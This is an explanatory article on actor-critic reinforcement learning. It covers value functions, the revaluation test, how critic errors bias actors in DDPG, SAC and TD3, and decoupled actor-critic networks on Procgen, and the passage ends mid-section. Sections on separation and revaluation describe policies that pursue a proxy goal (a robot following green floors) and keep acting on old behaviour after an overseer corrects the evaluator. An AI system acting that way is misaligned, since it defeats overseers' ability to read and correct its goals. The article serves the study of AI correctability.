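# Separate value functions and policies in AI systems, and whether the separation survives training

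## What does it mean for a policy and its evaluator to be separate?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, systems learn how to act from numerical rewards. Many of these systems have a policy, which chooses what to do, and an evaluator, which estimates how good a situation or choice is. The evaluator helps improve the policy's choices, either by guiding its training or by comparing options just before the system acts. After training, the policy may pursue what the evaluator measures, or something else that received the same scores. Changing the evaluator at that point may alter the system's behavior immediately or not at all. AI safety researchers study this to learn whether correcting an evaluator would correct the system's behavior.

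### States, rewards and values

The standard formal setting divides time into steps. At each step the system is in a state, meaning the information it has about its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In chess, the state is the position, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A policy, usually written π, maps states to actions, or more generally to probabilities, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. These definitions and the formulas that follow come from *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook.

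The system's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which may mean giving up some reward now. The quantity to maximize is the expected return, where the return from time t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In an example from Murphy (2024), an overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1.0 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The system therefore does slightly better by reaching its goal sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

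A value function is a forecast of the return. It comes in two forms, and subtracting one from the other gives a third quantity:

- V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], the average return when the system starts in state s and follows its policy from there.
- Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], the average return when the system first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage: how much better action a is than what the policy does in that state on average.

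Suppose a warehouse robot delivering a box can take the corridor, take the ramp, or wait, and this one choice determines the outcome of the episode. The Q-values are 1.0 for the corridor, 0.8 for the ramp and 0 for waiting. If the policy picks each option a third of the time, V is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.6. If the policy always picks the corridor, V rises to 1.0. The corridor's advantage then drops to zero, even though its Q-value is still 1.0, because an advantage compares an action with the policy's current behavior.

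Values also differ from rewards. As Sutton and Barto explain, the environment supplies rewards directly, while the system has to estimate values from experience and keep re-estimating them. A learned value function can therefore be wrong or out of date. It is also a forecast about one particular policy. Practitioners call estimating V or Q for a fixed policy "policy evaluation", which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes from control, the search for the policy with the highest return. The two parts are not fully independent even in theory, because the correct values usually change when the policy does. Some evaluators, such as reward models, don't depend on the policy in this way. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would rate an output, and its score for a given text is the same whichever policy wrote the text.

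Not every system learns both a policy and an evaluator. Murphy's classification of common methods includes some, such as Q-learning, that learn only Q. Their policy is simply to take the action with the highest Q-value, written a = argmax Q(s, a). REINFORCE, in its basic form, learns a policy and no value function. The question of separation arises for methods that have both a policy and an evaluator.

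### Three ways to combine them

In an actor-critic method, a learned value function (the critic) helps to train the policy (the actor). After each action the simplest version of the algorithm computes

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the old state and s′ the new one. This number is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value that the critic had assigned to the old state. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes the action more likely in that state, by a technique called a policy gradient. A negative δ makes the action less likely. The same number corrects the critic's own forecast. When the time comes to act, however, only the actor runs. Sutton and Barto describe policies of this type as choosing actions "without consulting action-value estimates". An engineer could delete the critic after training,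 and the robot would drive the same routes.

A planner uses its evaluator each time it chooses an action. It uses a model of the environment to build a tree of possible continuations from the current state, applies the value function to the states at the ends of the branches, passes those scores back to the root, and takes the action with the best result. Sutton and Barto call this decision-time planning, and they note that the planner typically discards its calculations after each choice. One of their examples is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned a value function by playing against itself and then used it to search a few steps ahead. Deeper searches produced better moves but took longer. Depth also affects how much the evaluator matters, because a search that runs to the end of the game uses the actual result, so errors in the value function no longer affect the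 choice.

Planning takes time, so when a system has to respond quickly, designers can use distillation, which means running the planner in advance and training a policy to reproduce its choices. The trained policy answers with one pass through a network and doesn't need the tree or the value function. Its answers may score somewhat below the best available ones, a shortfall called the amortization gap. Designers can also combine planning with a trained policy. For example, a game-playing program can search using a policy to propose moves and a value function to score positions, then train the policy on the search results.

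### Four senses of "separate"

Asking whether a policy and its evaluator are separate can mean at least four things.

In the plainest sense, a policy and its evaluator are separate when they use different weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) contrast two designs in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In a shared design, one network turns the raw observation into features, and two small output "heads" read those features, one to choose actions and one to estimate value. In a decoupled design, the actor and the critic each have their own network. Anyone with access to the code can see which design a system has.

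Separate information means that a policy and its evaluator extract different features from the same observation. Garcin and colleagues illustrate what the policy needs with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to know whether to accept or reject the part in front of it, so two internal states are enough. Predicting the total remaining reward requires more information, because the total depends on how many parts are left. A network that has learned one of these tasks may therefore lack information that the other requires.

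A policy and its evaluator have separate goals when the policy's implicit objective (the goal that best explains what it does) differs from what the evaluator measures. Suppose the warehouse corridor had a green floor throughout training. The evaluator scores deliveries, but the policy may have learned to head for green floors. Both goals produce identical behavior in training, so the difference appears only if someone later repaints the floor.

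A trained system has separate control if it consults an evaluator when choosing an action and the evaluator's scores can change the choice. A planner has separate control, but an actor running without its critic does not, because what the critic contributed during training remains only in the actor's weights.

A system can have any of these without the others. A distilled policy that chooses the same action as its planner in every state has its own weights but the planner's goal, and it acts without an evaluator. A network with shared weights can still have separate goals if its policy head favors actions that lead to states its value head scores low. Two networks that share no weights might learn the same features. A planner can consult its evaluator at every step and still bring about results that the evaluator would score badly, because its model predicted the wrong consequences or because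 it dropped a good branch from its search to save time.

It follows that "the separation survives training" is four different claims, which call for different evidence.

| Kind of separation | It survives training if | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | the finished system still contains both sets of weights | inspect the code and the saved weights |
| Information | the two parts represent different features of the same observation | measure what each part's features can predict |
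| Goals | the policy pursues something other than what the evaluator measures | place the system where the two goals call for different actions |
| Control | the system still consults the evaluator when it acts | change the evaluator's scores and watch the behavior |

Whether the separation should survive training depends on the kind of separation. For parameters, it is largely a practical decision, since developers can keep the critic or discard it. For information, "survival" is a slightly odd word, because the differences that matter emerge during training as each part adapts to its own task. Training is supposed to bring the policy's goal into line with the evaluator, so a gap in goals that outlasts training is a failure. Separation in control is useful after training, because a correction can take effect without retraining if the evaluator still helps control the system's actions. A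 designer who wants a system that people can correct should therefore keep the evaluator separate in control while aligning the policy's goal with it.

### The revaluation test

The robot's evaluator scores the corridor at 1.0, the ramp at 0.8 and waiting at 0. Suppose there are two versions of the robot, one with a planner that consults these scores before each delivery and one with a trained policy that no longer uses them. Both take the corridor, so an observer could watch a thousand deliveries without learning which version was which. Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action may come from deliberate pursuit of a goal, from habit, or from both, and that overt behavior alone often does not show which.

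Now suppose that people start walking in the corridor, so an engineer changes its score to −1. The planner compares −1, 0.8 and 0, and takes the ramp at the next delivery. The trained policy still takes the corridor, because its input hasn't changed and its weights still map this state to that action. Each delivery now scores 1.8 below the evaluator's best option, and the policy will keep taking the corridor until someone retrains it.

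Retraining may not be quick either. Suppose the policy still picks the corridor 98 percent of the time and each alternative 1 percent of the time, and that the critic has fully learned the new scores. V is then −0.972, so the corridor's advantage is only −0.028, while the ramp's is +1.772. The corridor's advantage is so small because the policy nearly always picks the corridor, which puts V close to the corridor's own score. Nearly all of the pressure to change comes from the rare trips on which the robot tries something else, and a policy that never tried anything else would get almost none.

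The comparison between the two robots gives us a general revaluation test. We change how the evaluator scores an outcome, leave the policy's weights alone, and see whether the system's behavior changes. If it does, the evaluator still influences what the system does. Otherwise, the policy alone determines behavior, even if the system's design includes a separate evaluator.

The idea comes from animal psychology, where experimenters call it outcome devaluation. Sutton and Barto recount the best-known version, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three such sessions, the injected rats would no longer eat the pellets. A day later, the experimenters put the lever back, now disconnected from the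 dispenser. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them sick. They seemed to combine the knowledge that pressing brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad, much as a planner does.

The design kept the rats from learning directly that pressing the lever leads to nausea, because there was no lever during the injections and there were no pellets during the final session. A test on an AI system needs the same precaution. If the policy's weights keep updating after the rescoring, that further training may be what changed the behavior.

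Adams ran a follow-up in 1982 that is more relevant to the effects of training. One group of rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and another made 500. Devaluation sharply reduced pressing in the first group and had little effect on the second. The usual interpretation is that long practice had turned a choice that depended on the outcome into a habit that did not. Psychologists still dispute how to interpret these experiments, and *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* cites recent accounts in which habits grow from repetition alone and do not correspond neatly to any reinforcement learning method. The experimental design is worth copying, but the results are only weak evidence about how artificial policies behave.

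When applied to a machine, the revaluation test as used here changes the evaluator's scores, which is different from changing the reward. Sutton and Barto describe a hypothetical rat in a maze with two successive left-or-right choices and four end boxes, worth 0, 4, 2 and 3. The rat learns to go left and then right, which earns 4. Someone then places it directly in that box, where it finds that the reward has dropped to 1. A rat that plans with a model of the maze will now go right twice, for a reward of 3. A rat that relies on stored Q-values will still go left and then right, because those values reflect the old reward, and it has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before they reflect the new one. This rat does consult an evaluator at every turn, but the evaluator is out of date. Editing the stored values directly would change the rat's path immediately.

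Language models make devaluation experiments harder to interpret. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sketches one for AI agents that offers two ways to devalue an outcome: set its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Telling the agent is easier, but it changes the policy's input. A policy with no evaluator could then respond correctly because it learned in training to act on such statements, so passing the test this way is weak evidence of an evaluator.

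An agent can pass a revaluation test without full planning. It can store a forecast of which states tend to follow each action, known as a successor representation, and multiply that forecast by each state's current reward. It will then respond to a changed reward at once without looking ahead step by step. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the earlier revaluation studies effectively changed only rewards and so could not distinguish this shortcut from planning. Changing which states follow from which actions does distinguish them, because a planner with an updated model adapts while the stored forecast becomes outdated. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the evaluator's scores still affect behavior, but it matters a good deal for predicting how the system will cope when the world changes and the scores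 do not.

The separation matters to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. If a policy shared its evaluator's goal and the system kept consulting the evaluator, an overseer could read the evaluator to learn which outcomes the system favors, lower the score of a harmful one, and expect behavior to change accordingly. The argument for concentrating alignment work on the evaluator relies on this expectation, which can fail in two ways. First, the policy and evaluator may have different goals, so reading the evaluator misleads the overseer, as when the evaluator scores deliveries but the robot follows green paint. Second, the system may no longer consult the evaluator when it acts. The overseer's reading may then be accurate, but correcting the scores does not by itself stop the robot from driving down a corridor full of people. Retraining can repair this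 second failure if it covers the situations in which the old behavior would cause harm.

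## Does the actor in an actor-critic system optimize the critic?

Whether the actor optimizes the critic depends on the method, because "actor-critic" covers two different uses of the critic. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's score, so the actor optimizes that score even where it is wrong. In advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), training adjusts the actor to raise the rewards it collects, and the critic mainly makes the adjustments less noisy. Most versions of A2C and PPO also use the critic to some extent to judge actions, so some of its mistakes still affect the actor.

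### From pole balancing to the policy gradient

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built an early actor-critic system that used two neuron-like elements to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart. Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that the task needed two elements because the only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, and the push that caused the failure might have come many steps earlier. One element held the policy, while the other, the "adaptive critic element", learned from the failures to evaluate the situation at every moment. The system adjusted its policy to do better by the critic's current estimate, which was still changing.

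The theory behind most later methods is the policy gradient theorem. According to *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, Marbach and Tsitsiklis obtained it first, in 1998, and Sutton and colleagues published it independently in 2000. It gives the direction in which to change the actor's weights θ so that the expected return J(θ) rises fastest:

∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s)

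Here μ(s) is how often the policy visits state s, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights, and ∝ means "proportional to". Changing the weights alters which actions the system takes and which states it ends up in. The effect on states depends on an environment that the designer may not understand. The theorem is useful because the derivative of μ doesn't appear in it, so a designer can estimate the gradient just by running the policy and recording what happens.

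The Q in this formula is the current policy's true action value, which is unknown. Actor-critic methods differ in what they substitute for it.

### The critic as a baseline

The simplest substitute is the return that follows the action, since its average is Q(s, a) by definition. REINFORCE does this. Written as an average over the actions that the policy takes, the gradient becomes

∇J(θ) ∝ E[Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

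The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken more probable, and the return Gₜ sets how far to move. But returns vary a lot between episodes, so the actor learns slowly.

Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return reduces this variation. The baseline can be any number that depends on the state and not on the action, and the usual choice is the critic's estimate V(s). Its average contribution to the update is zero:

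Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π ∇log π = ∇π and moves b(s) outside the sum, since b(s) is the same for every action. The action probabilities sum to 1 for any weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the first always returns 1.0 while the second always returns 0.9. The policy's only weight is the log-odds of choosing the first action, so ∇log π is +0.5 after the first action and −0.5 after the second. Before scaling by the learning rate, the updates are as follows.

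| Baseline | Update after the first action | Update after the second action | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.45 | +0.025 |
| 0.95 (the correct V) | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 5 (badly wrong) | −2.0 | +2.05 | +0.025 |

The average update favors the better action by the same amount in every row. With the correct baseline, each individual update also favors the better action. With a baseline of 5, the updates are about 80 times larger and nearly cancel, so a run that happened to sample the first action several times in a row would make it less likely, even though it is the better one. A wrong baseline therefore adds only noise, which can disrupt learning in a short run but does not favor either action.

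A baseline can be crude and still speed up learning. *Policy Gradient Methods* describes an experiment in a short corridor where the learner loses 1 point per step and can't tell the positions apart. In the middle position, the left and right actions are swapped. The baseline was a single learned number for the whole corridor, even though the positions have different true values. With this baseline, the actor learned much faster than with plain REINFORCE, using a step size 16 times larger than the best one for plain REINFORCE. Some methods for training language models compute the baseline without a separate network, by averaging the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

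When the actor is trained on complete observed returns, it optimizes the reward rather than the critic. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives an intuitive reason for this. The critic makes its estimate before the action, so it cannot assess that action.

A discount factor γ below 1 also trains the actor on a somewhat shortsighted version of the reward. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats total undiscounted reward as the real objective and γ as a way to reduce noise. In its analysis, γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, because it effectively ignores rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away, which is about 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

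### How critic errors reach the actor

Waiting for complete returns is slow, and long returns are noisy. A common alternative is the one-step error δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s), in which the critic's estimate V(s′) replaces every reward after R. This substitution is called bootstrapping. V(s) is still a harmless baseline, but V(s′) now helps evaluate the action, because different actions lead to different next states.

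Suppose two actions lead to states with true values of 1.0 and 0.9, but the critic scores those states 0.8 and 1.1. It scores the starting state 0.95, the first step has no reward, and γ is 1. Complete returns give the first action an average advantage of +0.05 and the second −0.05. The one-step estimates are 0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15 and 1.1 − 0.95 = +0.15, so the actor learns to take the worse action. More data from the same critic would strengthen that preference. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than noise because, even with unlimited samples, a biased gradient can lead to a policy that is not even a local optimum.

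*Policy Gradient Methods* attributes the bias in the actor's gradient to the use of the critic's estimate in place of the rewards that followed the action. Critics often learn by bootstrapping too, but the gradient would be biased even if the critic had learned entirely from complete returns.

Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues propose, lets a designer choose how much to rely on the critic. It adds up the one-step errors that follow an action, with weights that shrink at each step:

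Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first error, making it the one-step estimate. With λ = 1, the later critic scores cancel, leaving the complete return minus V(s). Values in between add some bias but reduce noise.

In the example, suppose the episode ends one step after the state that the critic misjudges. The estimate for each action is then (1 − λ)V(s′) + λG − V(s), where G is the true final reward. The first action's lead over the second is 0.4λ − 0.3, so the actor learns the right preference only if λ is above 0.75. A common setting of 0.95 is high enough. But if the final reward comes k steps after that state, and the critic gives the same wrong score at every step until then, the lead becomes 0.4λᵏ − 0.3. At λ = 0.95, this is positive for k = 5 and negative for k = 6. A high λ therefore reduces the effect of critic errors that actual rewards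 soon correct, but helps much less with errors that persist for many steps.

Schulman and colleagues note that δ is the original reward plus a bonus for any rise in the critic's score. This gives another explanation of the protection, because over a whole episode the bonuses cancel, apart from a term for the starting state that is the same for every action. In the example, the second action receives an early bonus because the critic scores its next state 1.1, then a correction of −0.2 when the actual reward is 0.9. A λ below 1 counts the bonus in full but shrinks the correction.

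A2C and PPO both use such advantage estimates. Designers usually set λ below 1, or cut episodes into segments and let the critic estimate the return after each cut. Describing the critic as a baseline is therefore exact only for complete returns, and approximate for these methods as people usually run them. The errors may be temporary, since the critic is learning from the same experience and would normally raise its estimate of 0.8 toward 1.0. They last longer when the critic can't tell two states apart or when the policy is changing quickly.

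### The critic as the objective

DDPG drops observed returns from the actor's update altogether. It is meant for continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, and its policy outputs one action for each state. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give the update as

∇J(θ) = E[∇ₐQ(s, a) ∇π(s)], with ∇ₐQ evaluated at a = π(s)

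The first factor is how fast the Q-value rises as the action changes slightly. The second is how the action changes with the actor's weights. Multiplying them gives the change in weights that moves the action uphill on Q. If Q were the true value function, this would be the gradient of the expected return, but DDPG uses the learned critic. Rewards influence the actor only indirectly, through the target that the critic learns to match:

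y = r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′))

Q′ and π′ are copies of the critic and actor that change more slowly, to keep the target steady.

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses its speed a, and the true value of driving at that speed is 1 − (a − 1)², which is highest at 1 meter per second. The critic has learned 1.3 − (a − 1.5)². At 1 meter per second the critic's slope is +1, so training increases the speed until it reaches 1.5, where the critic's score peaks at 1.3. The actor has then fully optimized the critic, but its policy has a true value of only 0.75, compared with 1 at the best speed.

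If the critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, its slope with respect to the action doesn't change, so neither does the actor's update in that state. This is the counterpart of the baseline result, but it is weaker because the inflated score also enters the critic's targets for earlier states and makes the actions that lead to the overrated state look better than they are.

SAC gives the actor a probability distribution over actions and rewards it for staying varied. In each state, the update moves the policy toward a target distribution proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where the temperature α sets how much variety is worth. It does this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. That is equivalent to maximizing

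E[Q(s, a)] + α H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy, or spread, of the policy in that state. The step is called a projection because the policy network can usually produce only certain shapes of distribution, such as a bell curve, and training finds the nearest one available.

In the misjudged states, the critic's errors can change the target substantially. With α = 0.1, a SAC-style target gives the first action a probability of 73 percent under the true values of 1.0 and 0.9, but about 5 percent under the critic's scores of 0.8 and 1.1. A larger α would make the mistake less severe, but it would also keep the policy closer to random when the critic is right.

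### Why the actor finds the critic's errors

Optimizing against a critic tends to select actions the critic overestimates, even if its errors are too low as often as too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's error on each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of the two is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) derives the general result for Q-learning, where choosing the maximum of unbiased but noisy estimates produces an overestimate that spreads to other states through the learning targets.

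DDPG never takes an explicit maximum, since its actor only moves a little way uphill at each update. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that overestimation occurs anyway. They compare the actor after a small update on the learned critic with a hypothetical actor after an update on the true value function:

1. By the critic's score, the actual actor does at least as well as the hypothetical one, since training chose it for that score.
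2. By true value, the hypothetical actor does at least as well as the actual one, for the same reason.
3. If the critic does not underrate the hypothetical actor on average, it follows that the critic overrates the actual one.

In the robot example, the critic scores the learned speed at 1.3, though its true value is 0.75, and the correct speed at 1.05, though its true value is 1.0. The critic overestimates the correct speed by only 0.05, but it overestimates the speed it trained the actor to choose by 0.55.

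To test whether the critic overestimates returns in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million time steps on two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the current policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated the returns on both tasks. The researchers also describe a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor adopts it, and the next round of training reinforces it.

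Their remedy trains two critics and puts the lower score in the target:

y = r + γ min(Q′₁(s′, π(s′)), Q′₂(s′, π(s′)))

An action now receives an inflated target only if both critics overestimate it. This helps only if the critics differ. Using a single critic and its slow-moving copy instead did not remove the overestimation, because the actor changed so gradually that the two were nearly the same. Even two separately trained critics are not fully independent, since they learn from the same stored experience.

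Using the lower score introduces a bias toward underestimation. In the toy example with errors of ±1, the lower of two independent scores for an action worth 0 averages −0.5. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021), which adopts the technique, acknowledges that it makes overestimation less likely by making underestimation more likely. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this bias because the actor moves away from underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error. That seems right for stability, but the system may rarely try a good action that both critics underrate.

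Taking the minimum of the two critics' scores is effective against overestimation, but researchers have not settled on it. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* proposes a different target meant to control overestimation better. Taking the minimum also does not change what the actor optimizes. In TD3, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, the actor is still trained to maximize the first critic's score alone, and the second critic affects it only through the targets. SAC implementations usually train the actor to maximize the lower of the two scores.

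### A critic that describes an earlier actor

A critic that was accurate can become misleading after the actor changes, because its values describe the earlier policy. The warehouse robot at first chose at random among the corridor, the ramp and waiting. Once it always took the corridor, the value of reaching that junction rose from 0.6 to 1.0. Suppose the robot must decide earlier in its trip between driving to the junction and using a side door worth 0.7. A critic that still reflects the random behavior scores the junction at 0.6, below the side door. If the actor follows that ranking, the robot visits the junction less often and collects less of the data that would correct the junction's score.

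One response is to slow the actor down. TD3 updates the actor less often than the critics, so the value estimates have time to settle. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* limits the KL divergence between successive policies, and derives a bound showing that smaller policy changes reduce the critic's error.

The problem is harder in off-policy training, where the system reuses experience that earlier policies collected, as DDPG and SAC do. Critic learning can then diverge even when the policy being evaluated stays fixed. *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation* (Maei, 2018) presented algorithms that provably converge in this setting. But according to *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025), the existing guarantees rely on learning rules that practitioners seldom use and often assume that the policy collecting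 the data never changes.

Bai and colleagues study functional critics, which take the policy itself as an input. An ordinary critic estimates Q(s, a) for the policy it was last trained to evaluate, while a functional critic estimates Q(s, a, π) and can evaluate a policy that has just changed. Changing the actor's weights changes its current action. It also changes the value of every action, because the policy will behave differently later. When the data comes from the current policy, the policy gradient theorem accounts for this second effect. Old data contains a different mixture of states from the one the current policy would visit, so Bai and colleagues compute the effect directly by differentiating the critic with respect to its policy input, which gives a term that an ordinary critic leaves out.

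Their algorithm fits the critic to a reference policy and then uses it for several actor updates. As the actor moves away from the reference, the algorithm tracks how much the change could magnify the critic's errors. When this exceeds a set limit, the algorithm makes the current actor the new reference and refits the critic. It also replaces the policy that collects data when that policy's data no longer covers what matters for evaluating the reference.

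Bai and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the average squared gradient of the true expected return shrinks during training, down to a floor set by the critic's remaining error. The actor therefore approaches a point where small changes would barely improve the true return, but only as closely as the critic's accuracy allows. The proof assumes that the critic is linear in a fixed set of features and that those features can represent the values of every policy under consideration. A neural network version, which the proof does not cover, performed strongly on simulated dog and humanoid tasks without taking the minimum of two critics. This suggests that some of the error the minimum corrects may be avoidable, though the algorithm also differs from TD3 and SAC in several other ways.

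### Which evaluator trained the actor, and what it leaves behind

For an actor trained on complete returns, the evaluator was the reward, and the critic had no lasting influence on which actions became more likely. For A2C and PPO with λ below 1, the evaluator was a mixture of observed rewards and critic estimates. DDPG and SAC actors learned from a long series of critics, each somewhat different from the last. The saved files contain only the final critic, and the actor may still behave in ways it learned from earlier versions.

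This affects what an engineer can achieve by editing a critic during training. If the critic is purely a baseline, lowering its score for a state does not change the actor's updates on average. In DDPG, lowering the critic's score for an action moves the actor away from that action. But the critic is still learning from the original rewards, so its score will tend to drift back, and the actor with it. A lasting correction requires changing the rewards. Even then, the source of the training signal does not determine which goal the actor learns, as the robot that follows green floors shows.

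Once training ends and the engineer deletes the critic, how much of the critic's information remains in the actor depends on the method. A DDPG actor keeps only the action the critic scored highest. The robot's policy network outputs a speed of 1.5, with no record that the critic gave this speed a score of 1.3 or that a speed of 1.4 would have scored almost as well. If a SAC actor matches its target exactly, it also preserves the differences between scores, because the difference between two actions' scores equals α times the log of the ratio of their probabilities. At α = 0.1, probabilities of about 95 and 5 percent imply a difference of about 0.3. The scores themselves can't be recovered, since 1.1 and 0.8 would produce the same probabilities as 0.4 and 0.1.

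The action probabilities of an actor trained by the plain policy gradient are a poor measure of how much the actions differ in value. As *Policy Gradient Methods* explains, training keeps raising the preference for the best action without limit, so a probability of 99 percent might reflect a large advantage or a small one combined with long training.

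## Do separate networks make the actor and critic learn different things?

Separate networks make the actor and critic learn somewhat different things. The actor's features carry more information about actions, while the critic's carry more about the particular game level and what will happen next. The difference shrinks if training copies value information from the critic to the actor. Most of the evidence comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with levels generated from random seeds. Researchers usually train agents on 200 levels and test them on new ones.

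### Four designs

| Design | Weights in common | How value information reaches the actor's features |
|---|---|---|
| One trunk, two heads | all but the last layers | the critic's gradient updates the trunk directly |
| Partial separation | the early layers | the critic's gradient updates the early layers |
| Two full networks | none | only through the critic's effect on the actor's updates |
| Two networks with distillation | none | the actor's network periodically trains to predict values |

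AlphaZero's actor and critic share weights, so the two tasks can interfere. Training multiplies the critic's objective by a constant c and adds it to the actor's, so both gradients affect each shared weight. Suppose the actor's gradient would raise a weight by 0.2 and the critic's would lower it by 0.5. With c = 0.5, the weight falls by 0.05, even though the actor needs it to rise. A smaller c reduces the critic's interference with the actor but slows the critic's learning, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that an inaccurate critic can destabilize training.

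Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, pointed out another problem with sharing a network: it practically forces the actor and critic to reuse each batch of experience equally often, although the critic benefits from more passes. Their algorithm, PPG, uses two networks and alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, each network trains on its own task. After 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase trains an extra value head on the actor's network, with a KL penalty for changing the action probabilities. This adds value-related features to the actor's network while keeping its behavior nearly the same. PPG learned faster than a well-tuned PPO with a shared network in nearly every Procgen game.

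Separate weights were not essential to this result. PPG did almost as well when Cobbe and colleagues used a single network and blocked the critic's gradient from the shared layers except during the auxiliary phase. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) describes a similar pattern in off-policy training, where a shared network was unstable unless the critic's updates were blocked from changing it.

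Simply splitting the network can also fail. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports that in tests by Cobbe and colleagues, PPO with two networks did far worse than PPO with one and made no progress on many games. Raileanu and Fergus think this happens because policy gradients are too sparse and noisy to teach a network to interpret images, while value errors provide a denser signal.

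Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, estimated the noise in the actor's and critic's gradients relative to the size of the true gradient. At the end of training on three Atari games, this ratio averaged 220.5 for the actor and 17.5 for the critic. They also trained small networks on two unrelated functions, sin(5x) and cos(5x), and added noise to the data for the first. With enough noise, accuracy on the second function fell in a shared network but not in two separate networks with the same total number of parameters.

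Their algorithm, also called DNA, uses separate networks for the actor and critic, with training settings chosen to suit each. The actor learns from batches of 2,048 with λ = 0.8, and the critic from batches of 256 with λ = 0.95. A distillation phase then trains the actor's network to reproduce the critic's predictions. DNA clearly beat PPG and a PPO of similar size on a benchmark of five Atari games, but the algorithms differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of separation.

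### Why values need details that actions do not

Raileanu and Fergus argue that the actor and critic also need different information. In their example, two levels of the Procgen game Ninja open with scenes that differ only in decoration, such as a black or a blue background, and the best move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening scenes are worth about 9.8 and 9.5. A critic can therefore reduce its error by associating black backgrounds with higher values. If the actor shares a trunk with the critic, it may come to rely on the background too and then fail on new levels.

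Their first algorithm, DAAC, has two networks, and the actor's network also learns to predict advantages. This replaces the training signal that a simple split removes. Advantages compare actions within a state, so they should depend less on how much of the level remains. The full version, IDAAC, adds a third network that guesses from the actor's features which of two observations came first in an episode. Training then adjusts those features to make the guess as uncertain as possible. With ordinary PPO at 100, the average Procgen scores were:

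| Method | Training levels | All levels, mostly new |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC did better on new ones. In tests on four games, DAAC lost some of its lead on new levels when the actor's network predicted values instead of advantages, or when one network did everything. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they lack a firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps. DAAC is still in use, for example in *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), which uses it to improve performance on new tasks.

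### Is partial separation enough?

Two networks take more compute to run than one, so *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2024) tests how much separation is necessary. The network had 15 convolutional layers, which process images. The paper compares sharing all 15 between the actor and critic, the first 10 ("late separation"), the first 5 ("early separation") and none.

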